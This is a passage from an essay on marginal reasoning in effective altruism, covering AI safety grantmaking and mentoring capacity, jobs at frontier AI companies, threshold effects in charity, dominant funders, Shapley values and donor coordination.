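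Another reader divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers for each, which seemed a light load. A Coefficient grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field with funding. The ratio is also an average, so it can't show what a 51st grantmaker would add. Better evidence against a severe shortage of grantmakers comes from Peter Favaloro, who set up Open Philanthropy's new technical grantmaking team. He also thought a lack of grantmakers had held the work back, but when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

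Coefficient can also get more from its existing staff. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after first speaking with him.

One rejected applicant wrote that an employer who leaves a post open while turning away qualified people isn't short of talent. Coefficient's technical team accepts that its hiring standard may be too high, but fears that lowering it a lot would do lasting damage. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 2026, recommends the work to people who suit it and warns that even entry-level jobs are hard to get. (Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the guide's author.) If Coefficient would hire someone, the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty may be close to 100%. But most applicants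 won't get the job, so they will add nothing by applying.

### Researchers and mentors

Research has a similar bottleneck in training places. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each and admits 4–7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per cohort. Opening another place adds a trainee, whereas one more applicant of ordinary ability adds almost nothing, and one who wins a place mostly displaces someone nearly as good.

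More than 80% of MATS alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure is an average for people who passed a very selective process, and some of them would have entered the field without MATS. It doesn't show how the best rejected applicants would have done if admitted.

Whether another training place is worth opening depends on how much supervision it requires. Suppose a senior researcher does 100 units of work a year and gives up 10 to supervise each trainee. A trainee who produces 30 adds 20 overall, but one who produces 5 reduces the field's output by 5 that year, so training them is worthwhile only if they contribute enough in later years. A new mentor who takes on five of the stronger trainees gives up 50 units of their own work and gains 150 from the trainees, which doubles their contribution from 100 to 200. Experienced people are therefore worth more at the margin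 than their own research output. Muehlhauser reports the same limit in grantmaking. Coefficient has hired people straight from university who did well, but it can hire only a limited number before it needs more managers.

AI may change how much one more person adds. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, on using language models to research how people can supervise more capable AI. Muehlhauser reports that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI research and development to be fully automated within a year or two. If AI does the routine experiments that juniors now learn on, a newcomer's labour will be worth less, and the time of people who can choose good questions and check the answers will be worth more. But a newcomer who can direct several AI systems might add far more than newcomers could before. Neither the report nor the forecasts show which effect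 will be larger.

### Jobs at frontier AI companies

Someone who joins a company that builds the most advanced AI may make AI safer but may also speed up its development, leaving less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at these companies, including sales and recruitment, mainly speed up development, and it advises against them unless you greatly trust the company's leaders. It thinks better of jobs in safety research, security and some areas of policy, though these can speed up development too. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably accelerated the whole field.

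People sometimes defend taking a job that advances AI by pointing out how many others already do the same work. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more is an increase of 1/6,000. If 6,000 researchers move AI forward by a year every year, each contributes on average 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. But everyone working on safety loses that hour and a half, which for 1,400 people adds up to about 12 weeks of one person's work.

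The 1/6,000 figure is an average. Suppose that progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.3, because they share limited computing power and often have the same ideas. One more researcher then adds only three-tenths of the average, and the safety field loses under four weeks of work. But if only 300 of the 6,000 determine the rate of progress and the newcomer joins them, the same formula gives 1/1,000 of a year. The safety field then loses about 1.4 years of work, more than the newcomer could do in a year of full-time safety research. The exponent and the group of 300 are invented, but they show that one more researcher's effect can vary 20-fold at the same headcount.

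Saying that the company would have hired someone else is also a weak defence. 80,000 Hours argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of people, and that the person with the offer would probably do the harmful work better than the next candidate. It also mentions that faster progress now could have a benefit, because if progress slows while computing power keeps growing, AI might later advance faster and leave people less time to adapt.

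In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith makes a careful argument for taking a job at an AI company. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet. He took the job because he thought he was especially well suited to it and would learn a lot.

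He also thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it, though he isn't sure. He recognises that this judgment about the company's overall effect doesn't settle his own choice. He expects an employee, by default, to strengthen whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company usually does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He gives the example of safety researchers whose work he thinks is good even though their employers may do more harm than good.

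One reader thought Carlsmith's post made a better case against working at Anthropic than for it, and suggested that he lobby for an international treaty. Other critics argue that companies favour safety research that helps their products, and that pay and company culture lead staff to play down the risks. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that research into dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Carlsmith accepts some of these worries and concedes that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care about safety.

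Coefficient Giving thinks many of the companies' staff could do more good by starting their own projects, an objection that doesn't depend on the companies being harmful. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund these people. Coefficient is recruiting when it makes this argument, but it has the money to back its offer.

Carlsmith's case is strong for work only an insider can do, such as writing the rules for Claude. It is weaker for research that an outside group could do nearly as well, even though companies offer better models and more computing power. Safety funding has grown several-fold since 2024, so a capable researcher who joins a company now gives up a better alternative than they would have then.

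## When does judging the next unit mislead?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a little more money or labour does a little more good. But some projects do no good until they reach a certain size, and *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that charity evaluators overlook this.

### Lumpy benefits

Côté and Steuwer call the evaluators' method "myopic marginalism". An evaluator estimates how much good a charity's past dollars did, ideally the most recent ones, and assumes that the next dollar will do about as much. This assumption works for bed nets, because one more net does about as much good as the last. It fails for a farmer whose field is full of boulders that each take two people to lift. One worker alone can't lift any of them, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the first would never hire anyone.

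Their main example is infibulation, the worst form of female genital mutilation. In some communities men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, so the first families to stop may leave their daughters worse off. Each family that stops makes it easier for the next, and once enough have stopped, the rest gain by stopping too. Footbinding in China ended within a generation after lasting a thousand years. If the tipping point is the 300th family, persuading the first 299 does no good or even some harm, and persuading the 300th ends the practice. A charity that has persuaded 200 families would therefore have a dismal record per dollar, even though persuading the next 100 would end the practice.

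Nobody knows in advance where the tipping point is, so Côté and Steuwer think evaluators can't reliably compare such campaigns with bed nets. They conclude that donors may support either, but would still rule out giving to wealthy universities or to churches in rich areas. When choosing among campaigns, they favour groups that are transparent and good at meeting their own goals, and methods with some experimental support, such as publishing polls that show how many people want change.

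A defender of marginal reasoning can reply, as with a bulk order of bed nets, that a donor doesn't need to know where the step is. Suppose ending the practice is worth 1,000 units, and the tipping point is equally likely to be any number of families from 1 to 1,000. The first family then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of tipping the balance, so persuading it is worth one unit on average. If 600 families have stopped and the practice survives, the tipping point must be among the remaining 400. The next family now has a 1-in-400 chance of tipping the balance, so persuading it is worth 2.5 units on average, even though the campaign has achieved nothing so far.

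Côté and Steuwer are therefore right that past returns can be a bad guide, but a forecast of what the next unit will do is still a marginal judgment. GiveWell already goes beyond past returns when it asks charities what they would do at several levels of funding.

The expected-value reply fails when a donor knows that the step is far away. Côté and Steuwer mention a water treatment plant, which does nothing until someone has covered its fixed costs. Suppose those costs are $10 million. A gift of $1,000 makes the difference only if other gifts fall short by $1,000 or less. If the other gifts are equally likely to total anything from $9 million to $11 million, the gift has a 1 in 2,000 chance of making the difference. It pays for only a ten-thousandth of the plant, so on average it does five times as much good as its share of the cost would suggest. But if the other gifts will total between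 $2 million and $4 million, the chance is zero, however valuable the plant would be. The donor should then give elsewhere, find someone who can cover the rest, or make a pledge that falls due only if the project reaches its target, as on Kickstarter.

Some donors will prefer bed nets because the evidence is better. Côté and Steuwer consider this preference reasonable but deny that everyone must share it. They add that if all effective altruists always chose the safer option, they would always favor health and income over liberty and justice, which are harder to measure. That is a good reason for a movement to take some risks, but it doesn't mean that any particular donor should.

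### Increasing returns and political reform

Returns are increasing when each unit adds more than the one before, and a threshold is an extreme case. Increasing returns may explain part of an older complaint that effective altruism neglects politics. In her 2015 review *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan wrote that the movement tacitly treats "the individual, not the community, class or state" as the proper object of moral theory. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* quotes this and summarises a 2018 defence by Brian Berkey. Berkey found that each version of the complaint either depends on an implausible view or doesn't conflict with the movement's principles, which recommend political reform if it does the most good.

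Alexander Dietz replied that the principles themselves are at fault. He imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who each choose between options A and B. If both choose A, the result is worth 2. If both choose B, it is worth 1, and if they choose differently, it is worth nothing. If one donor chooses B, the other does the most good by also choosing B. Both can therefore follow the principle of doing the most good and still end up with 1 instead of 2. Dietz thinks they also need an obligation that applies to them as a group.

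Broi doubts that a group obligation would help. If Alice and Bob both understand the game and each knows that the other does, they already have reason to choose A. If they don't, neither can use a group obligation to predict what the other will do. Real donors can also talk to each other.

Broi's own criticism targets two working assumptions rather than the principles: that returns diminish, and that donors should take the cheapest opportunities, or "low-hanging fruit", first. He changes one number in Dietz's game, so that the result is worth 0.6 if the donors choose different options. B is now like an ordinary charity, where the first gift adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.4. A is like a political reform that needs both gifts. Donors who look only at the next gift choose B each time, because a single gift to A adds nothing. They end up with a total of 1, when both giving to A would have produced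 2.

Donors would find the better option if they compared how much good their combined gifts would do in each case. If the combined sum is s, the good done per dollar is [B(R + s) − B(R)] / s, which is close to the slope of the returns curve when s is small. In Broi's game, s is two gifts, and the reform does 1 unit of good per gift while the charity does 0.5. Donors facing increasing returns may therefore need to pool their money or save it until they have enough.

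Taking the easiest opportunities first can also make reform harder. Broi cites an argument that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the most discerning users move to it and stop pressing the government to improve. In that case, the charity's work changes the returns curve for political campaigning, and evaluating the two separately would miss this harm.

These arguments don't show that marginal reasoning excludes political reform. Broi claims only that the movement might wrongly ignore a reform, not that he has found a case where it did. He also concedes that when nobody knows how much effort a reform needs, expected returns may diminish after all. Effective altruists also fund political work. When Broi wrote, Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, treated legal and legislative work as a high priority. Coefficient funds policy work on AI.

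The larger problem is estimating what a campaign adds. Suppose a law would be worth 1 million units of good. If a $10 million campaign would raise its chance of passing from 10% to 12%, the campaign is worth 20,000 units. If it would raise the chance only to 10.5%, it is worth 5,000. Funders probably can't tell from past campaigns which estimate is right, yet many would make the grant at the higher value and not at the lower.

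Neglectedness is also a less reliable guide when returns increase with scale. If a field has to build alliances and public support before it can win anything, extra funding may achieve little at first and much more later. The small budget for AI safety advocacy is therefore consistent with either a very good funding opportunity or a field that is still too small to win.

### Donors who move the margin

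A donor can't estimate the good a large gift does by multiplying it by the value of the next dollar, because that value falls as the money goes in. Suppose a field with x dollars produces k ln x units of good, and one donor adds $300 million to its existing $100 million. Multiplying the gift by the value of the next dollar gives 3k units, but the true gain is k ln 4, or about 1.4k, less than half as much. Coefficient is in this position in AI safety, where it is on track to provide more than half of this year's philanthropic money.

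Relying on one big funder also creates problems that a returns curve doesn't capture. Open Philanthropy described several in October 2025, shortly before it became Coefficient Giving. Many of its top grantees in AI safety want to get only a minority of their money from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a charity accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets Good Ventures give about one more. With a limit of one-third, each outside dollar would let it give only 50 cents more.

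Good Ventures would otherwise have spent the unlocked dollar elsewhere. If a dollar is worth v at the charity and Good Ventures' marginal dollar is worth m elsewhere, an outside dollar that unlocks another adds v directly, plus v − m from the dollar that Good Ventures moves, for a total of 2v − m. If the charity is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, v equals m and the match adds nothing. If the charity is one and a half times as good, the outside dollar does twice as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. So a donor shouldn't count a match as doubling their gift without asking where the matching money would have gone.

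In policy work, the source of a grant can matter as much as its size. Open Philanthropy says that right-of-centre groups benefit from visibly right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. A dollar from Good Ventures might help such a group less than a dollar from someone else. Good Ventures also turns down some grants that Open Philanthropy considers outstanding, and some conservative groups may be a poor fit for Good Ventures.

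A dominant funder's mistakes can also affect a whole field. Open Philanthropy admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety research. It was glad that another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting some of that work in the meantime.

For these reasons, Open Philanthropy said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. The estimate is plausible, but Open Philanthropy didn't show how it reached the figure, and it was inviting people who give at least $250,000 a year to use its advice. The estimate also applies only to grants it would recommend. A donor who instead tops up a charity that Good Ventures is willing to fund fully may only save Good Ventures money.

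The figure predates most of the growth in AI safety funding. That growth has probably lowered the value of Coefficient's marginal dollar, which would raise the ratio. But other funders have grown too and may have funded many of the best opportunities, which would lower the ratio. The range of two to five is therefore a reason for a donor in December 2026 to ask Coefficient for a current estimate.

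### Who gets the credit?

When a charity needs both Good Ventures and an outside donor, each donor can say that the work would not have happened without them. Suppose a project worth 100 units will fail unless Alice and Bob both give. Each has a counterfactual impact of 100, so their impacts add up to 200, twice what the project achieves.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids the double counting. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add when they join, across every possible order in which the people involved could join. If Alice joins first, she adds nothing and Bob adds 100. If Bob joins first, the amounts are reversed. Each person's average is 50, and Shapley values always add up to the total.

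If Bob is going to give, Alice should use the figure of 100 to decide whether to join him, because 100 units depend on her choice. The figure of 50 is useful for sharing credit afterwards, or for adding up what several organisations have achieved. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, defends counting the full amount with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If two people together save two lives, and neither could have saved anyone alone, each should count two lives. Suppose one of them could have left to save a different person. If that rescuer counted only one life for the joint rescue, staying and leaving would look equally good, even though leaving would save one life and lose two.

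In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that people should use Shapley values to make choices. In one of his examples, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100, so Sempere expects people who compare counterfactual impacts to all join it and produce 100 units in total. Each person's Shapley value in that project is only 5, so people who compared Shapley values would work separately and produce 200.

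The example depends on everyone still being free to choose. If the other nineteen have committed to the joint project and can't back out, the twentieth person should join, because staying out would lose 100 units to gain 10. Sempere notes that when there is only one agent, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact, so someone who treats the nineteen as fixed gets the right answer with either measure. When all twenty are still free, they can talk and choose the plan with the highest total, as Broi suggests for Alice and Bob.

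Shapley values can also lead a group to do too much. Suppose three teams could each spend 2 units on a separate attempt at a vaccine, each with a 50% chance of success, and the first success is worth 10 units. After costs, one attempt is worth 3 units, two are worth 3.5 and three are worth 2.75. Each team's Shapley value is a third of 2.75, or about 0.9. Because this is positive, all three would go ahead if their only alternative was to do nothing. Teams reasoning at the margin would correctly stop at two attempts, because a third adds only 1.25 units and costs 2.

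### Waiting for someone else to pay

Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. Sempere points out that Newton and Leibniz each had a counterfactual impact of zero on the invention of calculus, because each would have invented it without the other. Two donors face the same problem when either could fill a charity's funding gap alone.

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) explains that if Alice learns that Bob plans to fill the gap, she will give her money to something else, and Bob will do the same if he learns of her plans. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell's preferred solution is for them to be honest and pay half each, which is also how Shapley values would divide the credit.

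A donor told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred a limit of $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same as without the gift. If the donor had given last without telling GiveWell, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, so that disclosing the gift halved its effect on SCI's funding instead of eliminating it.

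The same problem arose on a larger scale between Good Ventures and the many individuals who follow GiveWell's advice. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies:

- Under "funging", Good Ventures would wait until individuals had given and then fill the remaining gaps. Charities would get all the money they needed, but each individual's gift would only reduce what Good Ventures paid.
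- Under matching, Good Ventures would add a dollar for every dollar from individuals. That would encourage them to give, but their choices would determine how much Good Ventures gave and to whom.
- Under splitting, Good Ventures would pay a fixed share of each gap, whatever anyone else did.

GiveWell chose to split the funding gaps equally, except that Good Ventures would fully fund the most valuable ones. It recommended about $44.4 million in total. The economist Nageeb Ali, in notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), called splitting uncommon but defensible, partly because it didn't require GiveWell to negotiate with every donor. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objected that Good Ventures was so much larger than the other donors that its fair share was probably more than 80%. In *GiveWell*, Hoffman quotes a reply from GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, who thought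 it a major problem if individuals in effect ended up supporting everything Good Ventures funds, including controversial grants they might not choose.

Splitting a charity's funding gap gives less protection than it seems to against individual donations replacing money Good Ventures would have given. Suppose Good Ventures fills half the gap each year, and any unfilled gap carries over to the next. If an individual gives a dollar now, next year's gap is a dollar smaller, so Good Ventures pays 50 cents less. The year after, it pays 25 cents less, and so on. These savings add up to a full dollar if nobody else changes what they give. In practice, charities' needs change from year to year, so a donation now has a weaker effect on what Good Ventures gives later.

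The policy ended in 2016, when Good Ventures began basing its giving to GiveWell's charities on its own budget and priorities. That makes the waiting game less direct, but an individual donor still has to guess how a large funder will respond to their gift.

### Predicted futures as baselines

Every marginal judgment needs a baseline, which is what will happen if the person choosing does nothing. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people often get it wrong. In *EAs forgot what “marginal” means* (2025), she says that marginal thinking originally meant taking the people and organisations already working on a problem as given and asking what a newcomer should add. She now hears people call particular futures "inevitable" and use them as the baseline for their marginal impact, although those futures haven't happened and might be preventable.

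Elmore also complains that people keep following marginal advice after conditions have changed. Her example is the advice to keep quiet about AI safety while working one's way up in government. She always had doubts about it, but thinks it makes even less sense now that the public knows much more about the subject.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that Elmore's dispute was less about the word "marginal" than about which actions people expect to work. Elmore insisted that it was about the word, arguing that people use it to introduce assumptions without defending them.

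Forecasts belong in marginal reasoning. Kaufman's advice to give before Anthropic's employees became rich depended on one, and small donors could take that forecast as given because they can't affect whether Anthropic's shares sell. But people who might work for an AI treaty can affect whether it happens, so they shouldn't take its failure as given.

Suppose a treaty would be worth 1 million units, and 1,000 campaigners could raise its chance from zero to 5%. Their campaign would have an expected value of 50,000 units, or 50 per campaigner. If all 1,000 assume that a treaty is impossible, each estimates their own impact at zero and does something else. The treaty then fails, as they predicted. Nanda is right that the argument depends on whether 5% is realistic, and Elmore is right that someone who thinks the true figure is close to zero should say so and defend it.
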